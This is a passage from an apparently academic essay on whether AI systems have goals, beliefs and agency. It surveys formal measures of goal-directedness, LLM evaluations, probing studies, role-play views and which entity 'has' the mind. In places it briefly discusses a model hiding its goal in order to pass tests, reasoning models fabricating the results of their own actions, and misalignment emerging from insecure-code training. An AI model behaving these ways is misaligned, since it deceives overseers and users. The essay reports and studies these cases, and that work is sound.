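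where A is the probability of the system's actual moves according to all the agent descriptions together, and D is their probability according to all the device descriptions.

Suppose a system on a grid can move in four directions and might be heading for any of four places. It makes ten moves, and each is the single best move towards one of those places. The four goals were equally likely before it moved, which gives a factor of 1/4. In the agent descriptions, the system picks the best move with some fixed probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so mistakes are possible. Averaged over all these values, the probability of ten best moves in a row is 1/11. A is therefore at least 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44, and the other three goals may add a little.

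A device description uses contexts instead of goals. In the paper, a context is the kind of square in front of the system together with the system's last move. If the system has been in a context *n* times and made a certain move *k* of those times, the predicted probability that it will make that move next is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 4). The first move in a new context therefore has a probability of 1/4 and repeating it the next time has a probability of 2/5, which gives 1/10 for the pair. The table shows the results for ten moves spread over five contexts, with the same move made twice in each, and for the same move made ten times in a single context.

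| | Five contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| Agent descriptions (A) | at least 1/44 | at least 1/44 |
| Device descriptions (D) | (1/10)⁵ = 1/100,000 | 1/286 |
| Probability that the system is an agent | over 0.999 | at least about 0.87 |

The number of contexts matters because a device needs a separate rule for each one, learned from scratch, while a single goal covers them all. A system that turns many corners and always gets closer to the same place is hard to explain without the goal. If it only moves right in a straight line, the rule "keep going right" explains its path almost as well as the goal does.

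Even so, 0.87 seems high for a system that has only gone in a straight line. This is because the device descriptions cover every possible mixture of the four moves, while the agent descriptions cover only four goals. Suppose we used just four device descriptions instead ("always go up", "always go down" and so on) and allowed for mistakes as we do for agents. D would then also be about 1/44, and the probability of an agent would fall to about one half for the same behaviour.

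### Circles, detours and random walks

We can also express these probabilities as description lengths, since a good code describes an outcome of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits. Listing ten moves one at a time takes 20 bits. In the example with five contexts, the device descriptions take about 17 bits and the agent descriptions at most 5.5. Both are shorter than the list, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test, but the goal gives a much shorter description.

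In their own experiments, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. The table gives their results converted to bits.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 moves | 26 | 54 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | Agent |
| Took 66 moves to reach a balloon 36 moves away | 121 | 104 | Agent |
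| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93 | 44 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 moves | 204 | 208 | Device |

The system can evidently make many mistakes and still count as an agent, but a change of goal is a bigger problem. The agent description was better in the fourth case only because the researchers allowed the goal to change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent description needed 133 bits, and the device description would have been better. The device description was better in another run, where the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, even though one might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

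The random walk shows a weakness of the method. The formula gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device. But listing the 100 moves one by one takes only 200 bits, so neither description captures a pattern, and the formula cannot give the answer "neither".

Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds, as Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. The method would be hard to apply to a language model, which rarely receives the same prompt twice. A device with a separate rule for every prompt would rarely get to use what it had learned, so assuming almost any sensible goal would give better predictions. The coarse version of the design stance would be a fairer comparison, but someone would first have to turn its predictions into probabilities.

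Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing every possible computer program as a device, with shorter programs more probable. But some of these programs contain a goal and a method for working out how to achieve it, so an agent description could beat the best device only by a fixed amount, however long the system was observed. They suggest making slow programs less probable as well. Whether something is an agent would then depend partly on how much calculation each description requires. Dennett's practical reason for treating a chess computer as a rational opponent was also the amount of calculation this saves.

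### How much a goal helps with prediction

Instead of choosing between two descriptions, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better you can predict a system if you suppose that it has a certain goal. Their score is the average, over what the system actually does, of

ln p(move) − ln(1/n)

where *n* is the number of possible moves and p(move) is the probability you would give the move if you knew the goal and how reliably the system pursued it.

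In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. If you guess at random, the average logarithm is −0.69. If you suppose that the mouse wants the cheese, the average is −0.50. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two moves.

The score measures how strongly behaviour points to a goal, which is not quite the same as how much the system wants it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make such scores negative. The score also drops when a goal is easy, which they tested in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff. As they extended the goal from one square to four,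 its score fell even for agents that played perfectly, since success was weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it.

The score depends on which goals the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would tell us little. An agent that edits files is a better candidate, because a researcher can ask whether it is trying to make a program run, which is a result of its text rather than the text itself. They also warn that a low score may only mean that the researcher measured the wrong thing.

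### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model may fail to reach a goal because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They first measured how well a model did each part of a task on its own, then estimated how well it would do the whole task if it used those abilities fully. The score is

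(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

so 1 means that the model did as well as it could and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm. If a model's measuring ability should give it 17 cm (an invented number) and its towers average 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing its best.

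The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm, and averaging nine measurements would reduce it to less than 0.3 cm. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build those towers while the program sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

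Most models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

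The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just about one task. This order differed from a ranking by ability. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building towers to order but no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so it got a lower score. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But even with encouragement, models still fell well short of what they could have done.

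Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. From the design stance, this training explains the missing measurements, while from the intentional stance the model may be pursuing a second goal quite effectively. The score can't be used to decide between these explanations because it covers only the goal in the prompt. The models are also old by now, as most dated from 2024 and the researchers tested them in March and April 2025. The researchers tried reasoning models too, but found them difficult to test because the models often made up the results of their own actions.

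### A map and a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined this kind of test with a look inside the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was given the whole grid as text and had to find its way to a goal. The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide, with varying numbers of walls. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and in mazes, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was aiming for the goal and not just favouring certain directions.

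When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, the design stance explains the detours better, though the intentional stance still predicts most of the moves.

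A wrong move can also be sensible for an agent with a wrong belief. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the model's map of the grid from its activity before it began reasoning. The map was imprecise, but on average it put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Overall, 82.5% of moves were the best according to this map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map.

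This seems to show that many errors came from bad information rather than a lack of purpose, but some of the matches may be luck. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so many wrong moves will look right on a slightly wrong map. The map accounted for 88% of errors on the most open grids where the model made any, but only 37% in full mazes, where there is just one route. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map.

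It is also unclear whether the model uses the map the probes read. When the researchers edited the activity in one layer at the points where the probes had worked, the model's moves didn't change. Edits had an effect only when made in all layers at once and at certain other points in the text. The evidence is therefore weaker than for Othello-GPT, where changing the represented board changed the moves as predicted.

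### A goal for everything

A more general difficulty for behavioural tests of agency is that every system can be interpreted as having a goal and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, using a mathematical framework in which an observer ascribes to a system a goal and beliefs about its surroundings. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour is the best way to achieve that goal given those beliefs. They also proved that a behaviour can be the only best one for some goal and beliefs if and only if it is deterministic.

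The proof for deterministic behaviour uses a trivial trick. You can always say that the system believes any action other than the one it takes would permanently ruin its chances of success. A stone, for example, would fall because it believes that it will fail if it does anything else. McGregor and colleagues conclude that you can't identify agents just by finding behaviour that is optimal for some goal, and they describe this as a challenge for Orseau and colleagues' approach.

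The distinction about chance has little to do with agency, as language models illustrate. If a model always picks the most likely token, some goal and beliefs will single out its behaviour, but none will if it samples. Yet nobody would expect changing how a model picks tokens to turn it into an agent.

Even a sensible interpretation is rarely the only one. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a robot tries to switch off a stove with a remote control that works nine times out of ten. The robot can't tell whether the remote control worked, and it then goes to the stove and presses the "off" button. This behavior fits the interpretation that the robot believes the stove is still on. It also fits the interpretation that the robot thinks the stove is probably off but wants to be sure, since pressing the button matters only if the remote control failed.

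The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method gives a partial answer, because it assigns lower probability to longer descriptions. The trick interpretation has to list every move the system makes, so it is no shorter than a bit-by-bit copy and, by Dennett's test, describes no real pattern. McGregor and colleagues accept that such an interpretation would rarely if ever be useful, and say that their framework can't yet rank interpretations. Ranking them was central for Dennett, who cared how much better the intentional stance works for some systems than for others.

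### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

In some of MacDermott and colleagues' examples, a goal makes no difference to behaviour. If a grid contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may look just like one wandering at random. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, all its moves are equally good. Their score is zero in the first case and, if set up in a natural way, in the second. This seems right to me for a measure of evidence, since the mouse's behaviour in these grids gives an observer no evidence about its goal.

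Specifying the goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want to eat now or save the cheese for later. If all these goals predict the same moves, they get the same score. Researchers can separate some of them by changing the situation, for example by offering the mouse olives, but finer distinctions will always remain.

Examining a model's internals doesn't necessarily help. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the internal activity of versions of Llama 2. They treated learning from only one or a few tokens per text as a stand-in for having a goal, and the classifier could distinguish versions trained this way from versions that had learned from every token. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and gave the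 weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying each network's task. This is good evidence against expecting a common signature of a goal in the raw weights of many networks, but weaker evidence against probing the activity of one network, which has worked well for Othello boards.

Dennett would accept that a score reports the fit between a description and a system, since an interpretationist thinks that fit is what we should measure. But he would deny that this makes goals subjective. In *Real Patterns*, he contrasted his position with that of the philosopher Richard Rorty, for whom the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. He also considered the charge of subjectivity in *The intentional stance*, where he imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. Even so, he argued, they would be "missing something perfectly objective"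 if they never saw us as having beliefs and desires.

Anyone can check that assuming a goal shortens the description of the ten moves on the grid from 20 bits to 5.5, even someone who dislikes talk of goals. But the probability that the system was an agent isn't objective in this way, because it depended on which devices we compared the system with. In the straight-line case, it fell from 0.87 to one half when we changed them. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that such a probability means little unless the researcher states the rival descriptions. They also interpret Dennett's own view as giving up objective measurement, because several interpretations can be equally good. Dennett accepted that this could happen, but he didn't conclude that every interpretation was as good as any other.

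Dennett would probably not have been troubled by the question of exactly what the mouse wants. He thought that language forces people to state desires more precisely than they had them. He imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and is told, "Yes sir. How many?" A mouse never has to answer such questions, so there may be no fact about whether it wants this cheese or any cheese. A language model agent usually gets its goal in words, which settles some of these questions, but only for the goal its user intended.

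The objection matters more to someone who wants to find a goal that a model is hiding. If a model behaves well because it wants to pass its tests, a harmless goal may fit everything it has done so far, and a good score for that goal would be falsely reassuring. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without ascribing goals to them. That would test the behaviour directly, but researchers can't simulate every situation. An obvious way to choose revealing ones is to ask what the model might want and where that goal would change its behaviour.

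## If there is an agent, is it the model or a character it plays?

Asking what a model might want assumes that we know which thing has the wants. With an animal this is easy, because there is one body and it does everything. "Claude" or "ChatGPT" could refer to any of several things:

- the trained network, meaning the weights and the calculation they define
- one running conversation, meaning the network as it processes a particular text
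- the assistant character, with the name, manner and values that developers train the network to produce
- the whole system, including the harness, the tools and any stored memory

Suppose on Monday Ana tells an assistant called Pip that milk makes her ill, and asks for a pancake recipe. Pip suggests oat milk, and the harness saves a note about her diet. On Tuesday she opens a new conversation and asks about the weather. The harness will look up the note only if she mentions food. While they discuss the weather, does "it" know that milk makes her ill?

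| What "it" is | On Monday, after she says so | On Tuesday, while she asks about the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | No, its weights haven't changed, and it is recommending milk to other people | No, for the same reason |
| Running conversation | Yes | No, Monday's words aren't part of it |
| Assistant character | Yes | Yes if there is a single Pip, no if each conversation has its own |
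| Whole system | Yes | Yes, as people know things they aren't thinking about |

Two people could therefore agree about everything that happened in the computer and still disagree about whether Pip knows. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that even someone who regards a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to decide which thing the fiction is about.

### Working out who is writing

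The people who wrote a model's training text disagreed with one another, so it would be surprising if the network as a whole had one consistent set of beliefs. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models still sometimes form rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text so far. These representations then influence what the model writes, as the author's real attitudes would have influenced the author. For example, if a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model can continue it well only by inferring what else such an author would believe.

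Andreas illustrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one list of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything on both lists, contradictions included. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels.

It is possible to calculate how well a perfect reader could identify the author. Suppose that the lists are equally long and have nothing in common, and that the reader has seen *k* statements, all from list A. Type B is then impossible, and a type O author would have had an even chance of picking from list A each time. If the three types are equally common,

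p(type A) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)ᵏ)

This is 67% after one statement and 97% after five. Across all articles, a perfect reader would identify the author correctly about 98% of the time after five statements. A linear probe on the network's activity at the fifth token was also right 98% of the time, so if each statement is one token, the network had extracted nearly all the available information about the author. When Andreas set the network's activity to the average for type A articles, it wrote as a type A author 89% of the time.

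The network's articles contradicted one another, but about two thirds of them fitted a type A or type B author, each of whom has a consistent view. Andreas concluded that the network as a whole is not an agent with beliefs about this little world, although it can easily be made to act like one.

Larger models show something similar. Andreas describes an experiment with questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave any information about the questions. It is therefore hard to treat a wrong answer as evidence of what the network believes, since the same network would have answered some of the same questions correctly as Professor Smith.

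However, representing someone's beliefs is different from having them. A novelist's idea of what a murderer in her book believes also shapes the words she writes, but she needn't share those beliefs. Andreas claims only that a model has beliefs and goals in some contexts, in the same sense that a robot's planning software has them.

### Playing a part

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) treat a model in dialogue as normally playing a character, much as a novelist writes one. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that assistant would. We can then say what the assistant thinks, as we say what Hamlet thinks, without supposing that the network thinks anything. They call the network and its sampling process together a simulator, and the characters simulacra.

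Shanahan and colleagues compare the simulator to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a character in advance. Suppose you ask a chatbot to think of an object for twenty questions, then give up and ask what it was. It names something that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it never had a particular object in mind. In the same way, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models routinely write text before they answer, so they can commit to an object in this way.

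The role-play view also makes predictions. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. If it is playing an honest person with old information, it should give the same answer each time you sample it, but if it is making things up, its answers should vary. A model playing a dishonest car dealer should choose its lies according to what each buyer doesn't know, such as the car's age or its mileage.

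According to Shanahan and colleagues, a language model is "role-play all the way down" and has no true self with its own plans behind the characters. They don't find this very reassuring, because an agent that plays a swindler and has access to a bank account can take real money.

Their paper is about networks before reinforcement learning, and they say the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down afterwards. Some evidence now suggests that it does. Anthropic trains Claude to fit a written description of one character and its values. Beckmann and Butlin also discuss experiments in which models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, then behaved like a malicious character in unrelated conversations. In these cases the character comes from the weights and doesn't need a script in the prompt.

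Shanahan's older objection, that a simple chatbot can't check its words against the world, also weakens as systems gain cameras and ways of acting. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) accepts this for the word "belief", and *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) partly extends it to goals and intentions. This favours treating the whole system as the agent, rather than the bare network, because the camera belongs to the system.

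### Does acting need an actor?

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin raises two objections to the view that models are *only* playing a role. One is that users would find it hard to keep this view in mind. A reader of a novel easily remembers that its characters don't exist, but companion apps such as Replika use emotional language and relationship-building features to wear down this detachment, so users would have to resist the product constantly. This is a good reason not to rely on millions of people keeping up the role-play view. It isn't evidence that the view is false, because a mere performance can still be convincing.

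The other objection is that acting seems to need an actor. An improviser's character sounds furious because the improviser intends to portray fury. If nothing in a chatbot believes or intends anything, it is puzzling that we can predict it so well by treating it as a character with beliefs and intentions.

A defender of role play can answer that the people who wrote the training text had real beliefs and intentions, and that the network recombines the patterns those beliefs and intentions left in the text. Shevlin compares this to "exquisite corpse", a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only part of it. The result can be striking although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks the comparison suits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but not assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web, take in new information and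 cooperate with other agents.

Andreas's small network suggests that the general principle is too strong. It could write as a consistent type A author, but hardly anyone would look for an actor behind that author. An actor is more plausible when something in the system keeps track of facts that the character ignores. Suppose Ana asks Pip to play Gaston, a chef who thinks allergies are a modern invention. Gaston complains about customers who refuse cream, then gives her a recipe with oat milk. Given his beliefs, we would expect cream. To predict the oat milk, we have to suppose that something other than Gaston still takes her illness into account. The experiments by Smith and colleagues also suggest an actor, since Gemini almost always dropped its part when they told it that it could.

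Other cases fit the role-play view better. Anthropic had an instance of Claude, called Claudius, run a vending machine business in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods to customers itself, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It could do neither, so the best explanation is that it was saying the sort of thing a human shopkeeper would say.

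Shevlin proposes that models may be "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. These states would vary by degree along several dimensions, such as how far a belief responds to evidence, how widely it figures in reasoning, and how much feeling goes with it. Human beliefs vary in this way too. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, but they don't work this into their wider picture of the world, for example by explaining why it happened. Some philosophers place such delusions halfway between belief and imagination.

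By this measure, Pip's belief about Ana's diet is quite belief-like in some respects. It can affect advice about pancakes, cheese and restaurants, and it should change if she says she made a mistake. But it probably involves no feeling, and it ends with the conversation unless the harness saves it. This is more informative than a yes or no, but when Gaston recommends oat milk, it leaves open whether the belief belongs to Pip, the running conversation or the whole system.

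### Aura and the shopping cart

The philosopher David Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who think a new being emerged from their long conversations with a model. He calls a typical one "Aura". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he asks what Aura could be, and tries to answer without settling whether it has a mind. He says a system "quasi-believes" something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that it believes it. Interpretationists think belief is nothing more than this, but Chalmers leaves that open. According to *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them.

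Chalmers rejects the network as the thing we talk to, because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. A particular machine is also a poor candidate, because a data centre in New York may handle one step of a conversation and one in Texas the next, and each machine serves many people at once. The network as it runs one conversation, on whatever machines, is a better candidate. But some products switch networks partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to a reasoning model, and it still seems to the user that she is talking to the same thing.

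He therefore settles on the "thread", a series of running networks, each taking over the conversation history from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of the thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which also depends on machines around the world.

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that a single prompt can reverse the quasi-beliefs. If you tell the model to play a villain, the thread continues but its apparent values become the opposite. Chalmers could reply that Pip's values needn't change when it plays Gaston, any more than an actor's do. That reply works only if something stable persists while the model plays the part. The oat milk would suggest that something does, but a recipe full of cream would not.

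The essay also describes switching between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and predicts that the text would still be coherent. This case is harder for Chalmers, because the thread would pass between two companies' networks hundreds of times in a page, and calling it one interlocutor would tell us little about what produced the answers.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing persists through a conversation at all. Each step is a separate event, and the only thing that connects it to the next is the written record. In his view, the lasting companion is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than words carries over. As a network processes each token, it stores vectors that it consults when it processes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the first hundred or so draws on

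8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions = 64,000 links

each of which carries 128 numbers.

This is a good answer to the claim that the steps are barely connected. But the same network could recalculate all these numbers from the transcript, so the words and the weights together fully determine them. A different network would calculate different numbers from the same words, so Beckmann and Butlin prefer the network running one conversation to Chalmers's thread, and accept that a product that switches networks may switch minds. They think two other candidates also deserve attention. Both make the character part of what identifies a mind, one within a single running conversation and the other for the model more generally.

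In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) think that the character is a real pattern, in Dennett's sense, in the conversation itself, and that Birch looks for it in the wrong place. On their view, the user and the model sustain the pattern by predicting each other, so it can survive a change of machine or even of network.

Keeling and Street test this against a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Ascribing beliefs to the Queen helps predict the game. But the two players' minds explain everything that happens, and more simply than four minds would, so the Queen and the Bard have no minds of their own. Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character is different, and they reject the parallel explanation that the model has a mind and the character doesn't.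 The Gaston case gives reason to doubt this, because if we need beliefs that aren't Gaston's to predict his recipe, he looks very much like the Queen.

### What does ChatGPT want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism. According to Beckmann and Butlin, they look for the thing whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing a coherent and fairly simple set of attitudes, without dividing the system more finely than necessary. The network as a whole fails this test, because no such set covers both a patient tutor and a villain it might play. A single conversation does much better. This approach fits Lederman and Mahowald's three criteria for a good explanation, and it lets observers investigate which thing has the beliefs.

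It also suggests what ChatGPT wants. Shevlin notes that one can predict many of its replies by treating it as an assistant that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless. These goals are simple, but they can conflict. If Ana asks how much cream she could safely risk, we would expect a number if ChatGPT wants to help, but a warning if it wants to avoid harm. The explanation is powerful only if it specifies which goal usually takes priority, and in what circumstances.

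DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that the interpretationist approach ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. Goldstein and Lederman can exclude the vacuum cleaner if a simpler account predicts its behaviour equally well. They can't give that answer for an assistant if ascribing mental states predicts its behaviour better than any other method. Someone who still denies that the assistant has beliefs needs a further condition, such as the inner structure that Fodor required.

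In their 2025 defence of the "Whole Hog Thesis", Cappelen and Dever start from ordinary observations instead of a theory of belief. ChatGPT answers questions, makes suggestions and summarises documents. They argue that answering a question correctly normally takes knowledge, that knowledge takes belief, and that doing things such as making suggestions takes intentions and desires. They conclude that ChatGPT has all of these. Sceptics say it lacks other things, such as a body, justification for its beliefs and the capacity for pleasure. In each case, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT either has the thing or doesn't need it.

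The argument is weakest at its opening observation. Gaston also answers Ana's questions, but few people would infer from this that Gaston has knowledge. Cappelen and Dever deny that "ChatGPT answered" is pretence or loose talk, and for most purposes the sentence does seem plainly true. But it is true in the way that "the bank answered my letter" is true, which leaves open who or what in the bank knew the answer. Their argument therefore supports the claim that something has beliefs more strongly than it supports any claim about what that thing is.

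### Conditions for autonomous agency

For some philosophers, having interpretable behaviour is far from enough. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for being an autonomous agent:

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its standards arise from this self-maintenance, so that things can go well or badly for the system itself.
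- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does, and isn't merely pushed around by its surroundings.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its parts and the membrane around them, sugar is good for it because it would die without food, and it moves by its own activity. By contrast, a hospital patient isn't acting when a nurse turns her over, even if being turned is good for her.

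Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the last. They even find it hard to say what the individual would be, since the candidates include the prompt as it passes through the calculation, the network that transforms it, and the hardware it runs on. They call a model a "library-that-talks" and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to carry out his plans.

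Agents that work for hours with tools and memory have changed part of this picture. The table applies the three conditions to them.

| Condition | Does such an agent meet it? | Would more capability help? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | No. It can rewrite its notes, but a company maintains its weights and servers | Not if the condition requires a living body |
| Normativity | No. It sets subgoals, but the task comes from a user and its standards come from training | Not by itself |
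| Interactional asymmetry | Largely, once a user has started it | Yes |

Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. This poorly describes a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again while its user is asleep. They could answer that the error message is another prompt, but the agent chose to run the program that produced it, so more of the explanation for the correction lies in the agent than it would with a chatbot. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools and memory move a system in this direction, and that models with them may already count as "autonomous agents" if the term means only systems that carry out a series of tasks automatically.

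Normativity is different, because an agent could become much better at its work without anything being at stake for it. If an agent had to earn the rent for its own server, and lost its memory and stopped running when it failed, its continued existence would depend on what it did. This would give it something like the bacterium's need for sugar, but the need would come from how people had arranged its situation, and a less capable agent could be in the same position. Barandiaran and Almendros could add that the agent still wouldn't be making the thing its rent kept going. They think systems of this kind may never have a living body, and getting better at writing programs wouldn't give an agent one.

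Requiring an agent to maintain itself explains why we say that a bacterium acts and a stone only falls. But the requirement also excludes Dennett's chess computer, however useful it is to ascribe goals to the computer, so someone who means by "agent" a thing with beliefs and desires has little reason to accept it. It is also not enough to object that a model's goals came from outside, because people get hunger from evolution and manners from their parents. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that an agent can make other people's norms its own.

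They also describe a non-biological form of self-maintenance. A person's habits support one another, and her goals come partly from the identity those habits form. A philosopher, for example, struggles over a paragraph because she wants to go on being a good philosopher. An agent with lasting memory might develop a faint version of this if its notes led it to favour certain kinds of work and that work led it to write more notes of the same kind. The individual would then be the whole system, including its memory, since the network's weights would not have changed.
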